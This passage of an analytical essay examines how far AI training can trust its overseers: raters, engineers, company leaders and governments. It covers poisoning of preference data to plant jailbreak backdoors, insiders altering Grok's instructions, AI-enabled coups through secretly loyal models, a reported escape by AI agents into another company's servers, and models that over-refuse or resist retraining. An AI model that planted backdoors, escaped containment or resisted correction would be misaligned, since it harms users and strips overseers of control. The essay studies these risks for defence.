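Another reply is to avoid fixing a model's values permanently, so that people could correct a moral mistake when they discover it, as legislators can repeal a law. This requires less foresight than reflection does, because nobody has to predict what people will think in fifty years.

But a model that is easy to revise is also easy to make worse. Musk could change Grok's answer by the next morning, and an owner with different aims could use the same power to remove a lean that users dislike. Revision protects against moral error only if the people who control it are willing to admit mistakes. Revising a model can also be harder than changing an instruction. The reward models that Christian and colleagues trained kept some of their base models' values even after training on tens of thousands of human comparisons.

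People must also remain able to notice that something is wrong. If an AI system gave everyone a pleasant drug without side effects, they might never ask whether they had wanted to live that way. One precaution is to postpone drastic and irreversible changes until people better understand what they care about. That may be difficult if AI speeds up technology more than moral thinking, because people would face new choices faster than they could consider them.

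### Representing many views

Including more people would have helped in the example from 1850, since enslaved people would have rated defences of slavery very differently. But it doesn't correct errors that all groups share, and some of those affected, such as animals and people not yet born, can't rate answers. Representing opinion accurately also means representing views that a developer may have good reason to reject. Santurkar and colleagues warn that a closer match with some groups could mean matching racist views, so they advise against treating their similarity score as a target.

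No single model is likely to suit everybody. In the US part of *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, the most popular model came first only 45% of the time when people compared it with up to three others. Developers could let each user choose a perspective, but this approach worked poorly in early tests. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group usually brought it somewhat closer to that group, but gaps between groups remained. Elle found no evidence that similar prompts could steer reward models away from their biases. Even if the approach worked, it would not settle what a model should do when its action affects people who chose different perspectives.

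### Asking the public

Developers have also asked the public to help write the rules. In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The public's principles overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own. Anthropic trained one model on each set. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on a standard test, but the two models were about equally capable and expressed similar political opinions.

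In 2025, OpenAI had about 1,000 people from several countries judge answers and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The participants mostly agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed some passages where they disagreed.

Both consultations affected the rules, but the companies designed the process and decided how to use the answers. In the terms of *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, participants gave evidence and had little authority. They could not make a company adopt a principle or keep it. A thousand people can also share a moral error, although a public vote lets dissenters propose principles that the developer had not considered.

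The Trump administration has used executive orders and federal purchasing to steer AI models away from what it calls "woke" ideology, according to Schneier on Security's *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections*. An elected government has a stronger claim to authority than a company's owner because voters can remove it. But many users of American models live abroad and have no vote, and a government that can tell developers which values to avoid may also protect its own interests.

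## What if an overseer is malicious, coerced or captured?

Owners and governments can steer a model openly, through its instructions or purchasing rules, but an overseer can also work against the people who rely on him while seeming to do his job. A malicious overseer wants a result those people would reject, perhaps because someone has bribed him. A coerced overseer would judge honestly if he didn't fear for his job, his visa or his family. A captured overseer has come to serve the party he is supposed to check, perhaps because he hopes to work for them, and he may believe his verdicts are fair.

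Ratings from malicious and coerced raters may look identical in the data. Firing a malicious rater removes the problem, but firing a coerced one may not, because whoever threatened him can threaten his replacement. The damage an overseer can do depends mostly on his position.

| Overseer | What one of them can change | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Rater | Usually well under 1% of the comparisons | Other raters who judge the same answers |
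| Guideline writer | Every judgment on the kind of question the guideline covers | Raters who read it closely |
| Engineer with training access | The data, the reward, the model's standing instructions or the model itself | Colleagues who review the change |
| Company leader | All of these, plus who works there and what the company releases | The board, staff, regulators and journalists |
| Government | What every company under its laws may build, sell or export | Courts, legislators and voters |

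The table ranks overseers by reach, not by how likely they are to be malicious, coerced or captured. There are far more raters than leaders, so malicious raters are probably more common. But staff who notice a leader's misconduct depend on that leader for their jobs.

### Raters who lie on purpose

A saboteur can put every false label where it will do the most harm, whereas a careless or underpaid rater's mistakes are scattered throughout the data. Researchers call this kind of sabotage poisoning. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) gave an early estimate of how many false labels an attack requires. They imagined a rater who wants a model to behave well in every test but obey harmful requests whenever it receives a secret signal.

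False labels on 0.5% of the comparisons, or 212 of them, were enough to corrupt the reward model. Its accuracy at recognising the safer answer fell from 75% to 44% when the signal was present. Its accuracy on ordinary requests held up even when 10% of the labels were false, so a developer who tested it only on ordinary requests would not have noticed the problem.

Corrupting the finished model took more false labels, about 5% of the data. If 500 raters each supply an equal share of the labels, three could corrupt the reward model, but corrupting the model trained with it would take 25. Rando and Tramèr call this resistance surprising, but they tested models that are small by today's standards. They also found that fewer false labels were enough when training ran longer or the attacker targeted only one harmful topic.

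Later studies found lower thresholds for DPO, which has no separate reward model, the stage at which Rando and Tramèr's attack weakened. According to *SAFER* (2025), one team planted harmful hidden behaviour with 0.5% of the data, and another manipulated models by reversing 0.3% of the labels. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes tests across many models in which a slightly larger share of false labels could change the answers disproportionately. In another attack, a dishonest rater made a model's answers longer with little effect on its other behaviour, and a developer could easily attribute the extra length to ordinary taste.

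Developers rarely know which labels are false. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, therefore don't try to find the liars. Their method estimates, before training, how far each comparison could move the model if someone had reversed it. It then deletes the comparisons with the greatest potential influence, or gives them less weight. Suppose an attacker reverses at most K of N labels, and δ is the largest influence of any comparison that remains after the deletions. Then, compared with training on all the honest data,

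error in each training step ≤ error from deleting comparisons + K × δ / (N − K).

Yang and colleagues tested this on 160,000 comparisons with 30% of the labels reversed, which they describe as a severe stress test, not an estimate of what happens in practice. When the attacker had reversed the most influential comparisons, deletion reduced the distance between the resulting model and an honestly trained one from 0.155 to 0.018, where 0 means no difference. Deletion helped much less when the attacker steered the model towards a chosen goal. The distance was then 0.130 with only a penalty for large changes to the model, and 0.118 when deletion was added.

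The method loses honest data because it deletes as many comparisons as the attacker might have reversed, 48,000 in this test, and picks those that could have taught the model most. When an attack is small, losing this data can do more harm than the attack itself. The developer also has to guess K. If the guess is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, the method wastes more data. The proofs cover a simplified kind of model, so nobody knows how well the guarantee carries over to a full chatbot.

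Developers can also use fewer human labels. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that training on rewards from an automatic check uses no outside preference labels, so a lying rater has no labels to corrupt. This helps only with tasks that a program can check.

### Raters who exaggerate

Some raters mean no harm and lie only to get their way. Suppose five raters want answers of 100, 150, 200, 250 and 300 words, and the developer uses the average, 200. If the rater who wants 300 claims to want 800, the average rises to 300.

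Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) asked in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* whether a developer can remove the incentive for such lies. They call a method strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Two existing methods for combining feedback from diverse raters fail this test. They prove that under one of these methods, a single strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case.

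A fully strategyproof method exists, but with k raters, their average satisfaction can be as low as 1/k of the best achievable, or 1% with 100 raters. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result about voting, which implies that a strategyproof method must either always follow the same rater or always choose between the same two options. Satisfaction can be low in either case, because that rater may want what everyone else hates, or both options may be bad.

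Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for a method that leaves raters little to gain by lying. It estimates each rater's preferences separately and takes the median, then chooses cautiously where the estimates are uncertain. In the example, the median stays at 200 words whether the last rater claims to want 300 or 800. The possible gain from lying shrinks as each rater supplies more comparisons.

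This also has a cost. If each rater makes n comparisons, part of the limit on the method's error grows in proportion to

k / √n.

To keep that part constant, a developer who doubles the number of raters needs four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total. The method also assumes that the developer can adjust each feature of the model's behaviour independently, which is doubtful for real answers because longer ones usually contain more detail. A median offers no protection if more than half of the raters coordinate their lies.

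### Insiders who change the instructions

A single engineer can change an AI system's instructions without the agreement of other overseers. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin attributed the February 2025 instruction about Musk, Trump and misinformation to an employee who had come from OpenAI. Babuschkin said that the employee thought the change would help and made it without asking anyone, and that Musk was not involved.

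xAI let users read Grok's standing instructions, so users found the line and the company removed it. Euronews (2025) confirmed the removal and found that Grok was again naming Musk as a spreader of disinformation. Babuschkin took this as evidence that the system worked. It did work in the end, but only after the change had reached the public, and only because the bias was in text that anyone could read. An employee who trained the same bias into the model would have left no such line behind.

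At 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed Grok's instructions again. Newsday reported that Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball, video games or the name of a streaming service. When the computer scientist Jen Golbeck sent it a photograph from a dog show and asked whether it was true, Grok replied about attacks on white farmers.

Nearly two days after the change, xAI said that an employee had violated company policy by directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. By then xAI required a review of such changes, but the employee had bypassed it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company promised to block unreviewed changes and to publish Grok's instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub.

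Neither episode proves malice. The answers in May echoed Musk's statements about South Africa, so the employee might have wanted to please him, to embarrass him or to spread a personal belief. The explanations for both episodes also come from xAI, which had an interest in blaming one person.

A review might not catch every harmful change. In July 2025, xAI traced another set of bad replies to three lines of instructions, which Willison reproduces. One told Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering, and another told it to reply like a human and be engaging. A reviewer looking for sabotage could easily have approved both.

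### Leaders who no longer need help

The head of a company can order a change that an engineer would have to sneak in. In the 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a few people in such positions, or even one, could eventually use AI to seize control of a country. Davidson also discusses this in the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

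Their argument starts from the fact that coups have always needed many people's cooperation. In August 1991, hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government and failed within three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. As a rough illustration, suppose that a plot needs 100 people and that each has a 5% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that nobody refuses is

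0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%.

If obedient AI systems do the work of 90 of them, it rises to 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways a malicious overseer could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The leader of an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty, so that they pass every test but act for that leader once an army depends on them. Or a small group could keep the most capable models to itself and use them to plan, hack and persuade better than anyone who might resist. In each case the model might do exactly what its overseer wants, so a more accurate reward model would make things worse.

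The argument is about AI systems more capable than people, and armies still consist mostly of humans who can refuse orders. Competition would also make a coup harder, because no group could keep the best capabilities to itself if several companies and countries had similar models. But competition between companies wouldn't stop a president from replacing the officials in his own government.

The plotters would also have to trust their AI systems. A leader who replaced his soldiers with AI would have few people left to keep it under control, so a system with its own goals might take power. That risk might deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one would create a risk of AI takeover as well as dictatorship.

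Davidson and colleagues propose rules on how insiders may use AI, audits for secret loyalties, and shared access to the strongest models. Sharing access makes it harder for one group to dominate, but each party that gains access could misuse a model or let someone steal it.

### Models that refuse their own developer

Another remedy is to train models to refuse, as the Soviet troops did. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, which describes how its Claude models should behave, tells Claude not to help anyone seize illegitimate power, even if Anthropic asks. The constitution's tests of legitimacy include whether someone gains power by a fair process, whether courts and elections can still constrain that power, and whether its holder acts openly.

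Someone who wants illegitimate help can lie to the model, or split the work into tasks that each look harmless. A model may also refuse honest requests. Suppose a company's staff give a model 100,000 sensitive instructions in a year, and ten of them are part of a plot. A model that refuses 95% of the bad instructions and 1% of the good ones would refuse nine or ten bad instructions and about 1,000 good ones. Some of those good instructions might be attempts to correct the model. For example, an engineer might ask it to help write training data that removes a dangerous habit, and the model might mistake the request for sabotage.

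A model's refusal to help works best against a leader who needs that help now. A leader with enough time and loyal engineers could retrain the model until it obeys. To prevent that, the model would have to resist retraining, and then nobody could correct it if its judgment was wrong.

Anthropic's constitution prioritizes keeping Claude correctable. Claude may decline to take part in something it considers wrong, and should withdraw its help if someone has stolen it or if Anthropic itself engages in extreme misconduct. But even then it should not deceive people, sabotage their work, copy itself elsewhere, or resist retraining or shutdown. Anthropic accepts that this rules out resistance even when resisting would be right.

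Refusing seems better than rebelling while nobody can verify a model's values, because a mistaken refusal does less harm. But people remain the trusted component, since whoever controls training can train the model to stop refusing. Anthropic's leaders can also rewrite the constitution. Publishing it lets outsiders notice changes to the text, but they can't easily tell whether a model's training followed it.

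### Pressure on the people who check

An honest overseer may keep quiet if speaking up could get them fired. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out.

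The researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers' letter said he was careful to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety before its near-term interests.

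OpenAI did not specify what the researchers had mishandled, so outsiders can't tell whether it enforced a reasonable rule or punished people for doing oversight. Developers do need to protect secrets, some of which could help attackers. The dismissals also don't show that anyone changed a safety verdict under pressure. But the researchers fear that how OpenAI communicated about the firings has discouraged open disagreement, which could happen even if the firings were justified. Employees who are unsure what they can share may tell an outside evaluator less than the rules allow.

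Governments can pressure a whole company. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) recounts that in June 2026 the White House issued an executive order barring mandatory licensing of AI models, then placed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls. The Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June to cut off all foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't check the nationality of so many users, so it withdrew both models worldwide, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

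Anthropic said the government believed it had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, published in Just Security, reports that the company replied that the risk was no different from that of other models already on sale. In February, Trump had already ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to loosen contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to the think tank R Street. A second Just Security article notes speculation about a connection between the two disputes but says it is unclear why the government singled out Anthropic.

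The timing would fit either retaliation or sincere concern about a dangerous flaw. The order shows that officials can take a company's main products off the market at short notice, which gives its leaders a strong reason to keep those officials happy. It is not evidence that a government has corrupted a model's training, because it restricted who could use the models and did not tell Anthropic to change a guideline, a reward or a safety verdict.

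About two weeks later, the Commerce Department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. Its letter, quoted by Tech Policy Press, also lifted the licence requirement for Anthropic's foreign employees. The original order had therefore covered them, possibly including people who test the company's models for safety.

Anthropic restored both models on 1 July. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that the US now licenses advanced models in practice, under a framework the administration has not published. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that a White House official denied that the government approves companies' releases. While the rules stay secret, a company can't tell which disagreement with the government might lead to it losing access to the market,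 so it may avoid all of them.

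## Do more judges, divided duties and audits reduce the trust needed?

A developer who can't find one overseer to trust can hire several and follow the majority. As the earlier example of nine raters showed, this corrects independent errors but not a shared bias. If five judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time. If one blind spot misleads all five on a fifth of the questions and their average accuracy is still 70%, the majority is right only about 79% of the time.

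### How many votes is a panel worth?

Researchers who know the right answers can measure how much judges' errors overlap. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) did this for nine AI judges from seven model families. Each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and said whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people.

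Let φ be the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the judges always fail together. A panel of k judges is then worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

independent votes. Kohli measured φ at 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited panel with the same correlation would be worth no more than 1/0.39 ≈ 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right 72% of the time, whereas nine independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of that gap. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong about 9% of the time, so a unanimous verdict was much weaker evidence than it seemed.

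The best single judge did as well as the panel on these sentences, and beat it by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points on two other datasets. But a developer without an answer key doesn't know which judge is best. Voting is still a sensible choice in that case, because the panel beat its average member, who was right about 68% of the time.

Asking the same model several times helps even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 on one test for juries of Qwen3 models. At a correlation of 0.95, nine votes are worth 1.05 independent votes. Judges from different model families also made correlated errors when they shared a prompt. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-judge panels was right 89.61% of the time, while the best single judge was right 89.55% of the time and cost a third as much.

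Kohli's answer key came from people, so his test can't detect a mistake that the models share with most people. Such mistakes matter most if AI judges are supposed to catch what human raters miss.

### People who vote after a debate

People might make more varied mistakes than AI models trained on much the same text. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro and colleagues, tested groups of both and analyses 507 human judgments. Participants first said which of two general statements they believed, such as that someone had, or had not, built an aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. About half held the false belief. They then chose between two specific claims, such as that the US banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only paid for exploratory research. They chose again after reading a debate between two copies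 of Claude Opus 4.5.

Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who judged the claim under debate. Of these people, 21% switched from wrong to right and 4% from right to wrong. Consultancy, in which a judge hears only one side, didn't improve accuracy, which was 51% before and 49% after among 80 people. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, so a judge who feels surer after hearing one side may not be more accurate.

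The debate group started lower than the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve. People who began with the false general belief improved most, from 20% to 44% correct, but most of them were still wrong. When other judges read a debate and then answered a related question, they were right 58% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing.

Carro and colleagues also sorted judges who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted their votes as if each group had been a panel. Under majority voting, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. Giving more weight to confident judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest score of any method with human judges. The two final scores differ by only two groups out of 72, which is weak evidence that weighting improves on a simple majority.

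Judges' confidence is some guide to their accuracy. Those who rated their confidence at 75 or more after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. But a developer who uses these ratings also has to trust them. A dishonest judge can claim to be certain, and the consultancy results show that a persuasive AI system can raise an honest judge's confidence without improving their accuracy.

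The make-up of a group mattered far more than the voting rule. With confidence weighting, groups were right 86% of the time after the debate if most members began with the true general belief, and 44% of the time if most began with the false one. Whoever chooses the panel can therefore influence the verdict more than any single judge on it can.

Discussion did not significantly improve people's accuracy. In one condition, 127 people talked in small groups for three to ten minutes after reading a debate, and their accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.2%. In another, each person talked with two AI models that argued opposite sides, and accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change small enough to be chance.

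Larger panels of AI judges did not help either. Carro and colleagues instructed judges to hold the true or the false general belief, and found that panels of seven were not significantly more accurate than panels of three under any rule. Requiring three copies of one model to agree on a verdict lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. When the copies could disagree, judges in the minority gave up right answers 26% of the time but corrected wrong ones only 18% of the time.

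Discussion raised the accuracy of seven AI judges from 58.3% to 64.3%. The judges had different underlying models and different invented personal backgrounds, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. For panels without such differences, it is safer to collect votes before the judges talk.

Voting among several judges corrects random errors. It also helps against manipulation if a trick that fools one judge fails on the others, but a debater trained against a panel would learn tricks that fool most of its members.

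### Separate teams, same mistakes

A developer might try to keep errors independent by hiring raters in different cities through different firms. Software engineers once hoped to get similar independence in critical systems, such as aircraft controls, by having several teams write the same program separately. The computer would then use the output that most versions agreed on.

For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before it was run on a million more.

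Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. Given their individual failure rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests if their failures had been independent. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight programs failed.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and programs from the two universities had faults in common. For example, the program had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, which is true if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, which would lead people working separately to make mistakes in the same places.

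The experiment covered one small program, and supporters of the method disputed it. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse some of these supporters of making inaccurate statements about it. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later found that minor differences in how programmers work would do little to reduce shared faults.

Raters at different firms may likewise misjudge the same answer because it is hard to judge. Giving raters different methods seems more promising than choosing them from different firms. For the earlier research summary, one person could compare its claims with the report, another could recalculate its figures, and a third could read the report first and list what a summary ought to contain. The third person might catch an omission that the other two would miss. However, the person who designs these methods still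 has to think of checking for omissions.

The same problem arises when a developer combines several alignment schemes. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together one time in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they fail under the same conditions. They compare seven techniques, including RLHF, debate and amplification, and tentatively conclude that these share many weaknesses. A developer who adds debate to RLHF but recruits the judges from the same pool as the raters should expect the two schemes to share some weaknesses.

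### When more people mean more risk

A dishonest judge on a panel has only one vote. But some people can do serious damage alone, for example by copying a model or changing its instructions. If ten people have that power and each has a 1% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least one is corrupt is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%.

Adding people now increases the risk. If any two of the ten must act together, the risk falls to about 0.4%, the chance that at least two are corrupt. If three must act together, it falls to about 0.01%. Requiring more people to agree therefore lowers the risk, but for any given requirement, the risk still grows with the number of people whose agreement counts.

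In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan applied this reasoning to guards at nuclear sites and warned that hiring more of them can reduce security. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, sets out Sagan's three reasons: each new guard might be working for the attackers, guards may make less effort because they expect others to do the job (which Sagan calls social shirking), and an organisation that feels safer may take more risks.

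Ghaffarzadegan simulated a security force that keeps growing. Infiltrators eventually made security worse, and shirking added to the damage. Risk-taking did not reduce security by itself, but it made the system more vulnerable to infiltrators. The simulation assumes that the organisation's capacity to supervise stays fixed as the number of guards grows, so it is stronger evidence for adding supervisors along with guards than for not adding guards.

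How much shirking matters depends on how strong it is, which nobody had measured publicly. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, shows how sensitive Sagan's illustration is to this. In a version about people who review changes to a model's training code, one reviewer working alone catches 75% of harmful changes. If each extra reviewer lowers everyone's chance of catching a harmful change by 15 percentage points, two reviewers together catch 84%, five catch 56% and six catch nothing. If each extra reviewer instead lowers everyone's chance by 15% of its current value, five catch about 92%. Bunn recommends finding out how strong the effect is through exercises in which mock attackers try to get in. An AI company could do the same by having trusted staff submit harmful changes without warning the reviewers.

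Bunn also points out that a larger staff makes it possible to require two people for every critical task. This rule works best if one person's honesty doesn't depend on the other's. In 2004, thieves stole £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where two managers had to work together to open the vault. Bunn and Sagan write in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* that the thieves kidnapped both managers' families. Neither manager was dishonest, and a background check would have found nothing.

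Insiders also recruit each other. Bunn and Sagan cite a database of crimes, about 10% of which were conspiracies of several insiders. If a corrupt employee at the AI company finds or forces an accomplice 10% of the time, the risk under the two-person rule is roughly 10% of 9.6%, or 1%. That is more than twice the risk if employees turn corrupt independently.

Sagan told the Stanford News Service (2017) that insider attacks are unlikely on any given day but highly probable in the long run. For example, an attack with a one in 10,000 chance each day would have about a 31% chance of happening within ten years.

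### Dividing the work of training

Separation of duties extends the two-person rule from single actions to a whole process. In AI training, it would mean that different people write the guideline, rate the answers, train the model and decide whether to release it.

| Duty | What its holder should not control | How others could notice abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the guideline | Which ratings the company keeps | Raters report instructions that reward wrong answers |
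| Rating answers | Which answers they receive | Other raters judge some of the same answers |
| Training the model | The stored ratings and the release tests | A second engineer approves each change, and a log records it |
| Deciding on release | The choice and pay of the testers | Testers send their results to the board as well |

Dividing duties mainly protects against deliberate abuse. An engineer who wanted the model to praise the company's owner could not rewrite the ratings unnoticed, and a guideline writer with the same aim would need hundreds of raters to stay silent. But an honest mistake, such as a guideline that never mentions omissions in the model's answers, can pass through every stage.

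Raters also need a safe way to report a bad guideline. Bunn and Sagan describe a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems. Of these insiders, 97% had already worried their colleagues or supervisors, but their organisations had ignored the signs. A rater who could lose work by complaining has even less reason to speak up, so reports should go to someone other than the firm that assigns the tasks.

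Two-person authorisation is most useful for actions that one person could otherwise complete in minutes. Anthropic announced in 2025 that it required two people to authorise access to its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. An xAI employee got around the review of Grok's instructions, so software should block a change until a second person has approved it. The second person also needs time to understand the change, because a colleague who approves everything adds no protection against sabotage or mistakes.

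The rule lets either person block an urgent repair. It also adds a new trusted component, the administrators who decide who may approve what. If one administrator can grant himself both roles, he can authorise an action alone. The leaders who appoint the administrators can also get around the rule by replacing anyone who refuses to sign.

### Testing and scoring raters

At the rating stage, developers can mix questions with known answers into a rater's work. Suppose a rater gets ten hidden test questions, each with two options, and must answer at least eight correctly. Someone who clicks at random passes about 5% of the time. A careful rater who is right on 90% of such questions passes 93% of the time, so about one careful rater in fourteen fails.

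Hidden questions catch carelessness well, but they catch a systematic error only if the person who wrote them knew to look for it. A test with plain right and wrong answers would not reveal that a rater trusts a confident tone, but one with confidently worded wrong answers might. Hidden questions can also test resistance to manipulation if the developer includes wrong answers that earlier raters found persuasive. They do little against a saboteur, who can answer honestly except on the topic he wants to corrupt.

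The developer now has to trust whoever writes the answer key to get it right and keep it secret. Raters who recognise the test questions can pass them and rush through the rest. If the key is wrong, the developer will dismiss raters who answered correctly, which is worse than having no key.

If nobody knows the answers, the developer can score raters against each other. A method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 begins by treating the majority's answers as correct. It estimates each rater's error rate from them, gives better raters more weight, works out new answers and repeats the process until the results settle. Under ideal weights, a rater who is right with probability p gets a weight of

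ln(p / (1 − p)).

A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.4, so one of the first kind can outvote five of the second. This weighting helps with random error when raters differ in skill, but like the newer methods for estimating raters' competence, it fails when most raters make the same mistake. Kohli tried this and other methods on the AI panel with little success.

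Peer prediction tries to reward raters for honest judgments when no one can check the answers. Paying raters whenever they agree would reward them for approving everything. One version therefore pays them based on how often they agree on the same answer, minus how often their judgments of unrelated answers match. Suppose that half of all answers are accurate and that two raters each judge accuracy correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. They agree on the same answer 68% of the time and on two unrelated answers 50% of the time, for a score of 0.18. Two raters who approve everything agree 100% of the time in both cases, so they score 0.

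Suppose that the raters ignore accuracy, approving every long answer and rejecting every short one, and that half of the answers are long. They agree on the same answer every time and on unrelated answers half the time, so they score 0.5. A shared shortcut like this, or copying the same chatbot, would therefore score almost three times as high as honest work.

Peer prediction gives raters a reason to make an effort when they cannot easily coordinate, which reduces random error and some dishonesty. But it makes systematic error worse if a shortcut is obvious to everyone. The developer has to trust that the raters are not coordinating, and whoever designs the payments has to know which shortcuts are available.

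### Outside audits

Internal checks depend on the company that runs them, but an outside auditor can have other people redo a random sample of the company's ratings. Rando and Tramèr corrupted a reward model by falsifying 0.5% of the comparisons. At that rate, an auditor who rechecks 100 comparisons has a 39% chance of drawing at least one false label, and must recheck about 600 to raise the chance to 95%. The auditor must then recognise the label as false and distinguish a lie from an ordinary mistake.

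Auditors should also test the company's controls, since these often look stronger than they are. Bunn and Sagan describe a study of 120 types of tamper-evident seals. All of them could be defeated without detection by the usual inspection, in about five minutes on average. Auditors could run a comparable test at an AI company by asking a volunteer to change a guideline, a batch of ratings or a standing instruction without approval, then checking whether anyone notices.

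A company that pays its auditor can choose a lenient one, restrict what the auditor sees, or discourage its own staff from talking. The researchers OpenAI fired fear that it has discouraged its staff in this way. A public regulator can demand access. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission request information from companies that provide general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or through independent experts, and restrict their sale in the EU. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

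These powers apply to the leaders who can override a company's own two-person rules, so they address bad intent where internal checks are weakest. An evaluation may also expose manipulation if the Commission's experts choose the evidence themselves. It will reveal a systematic error only if those experts don't share it. Random errors in individual ratings are too small to concern a regulator.

People would then have to trust the Commission's officials and experts to be competent and to resist pressure from governments and from companies that might later hire them. Sagan's warning about guards also applies to these officials and experts, because every evaluator with access to a model's weights is one more person who could steal them. In the database of thefts from guarded non-nuclear sites that Bunn and Sagan cite, guards committed 41% of the insider thefts.
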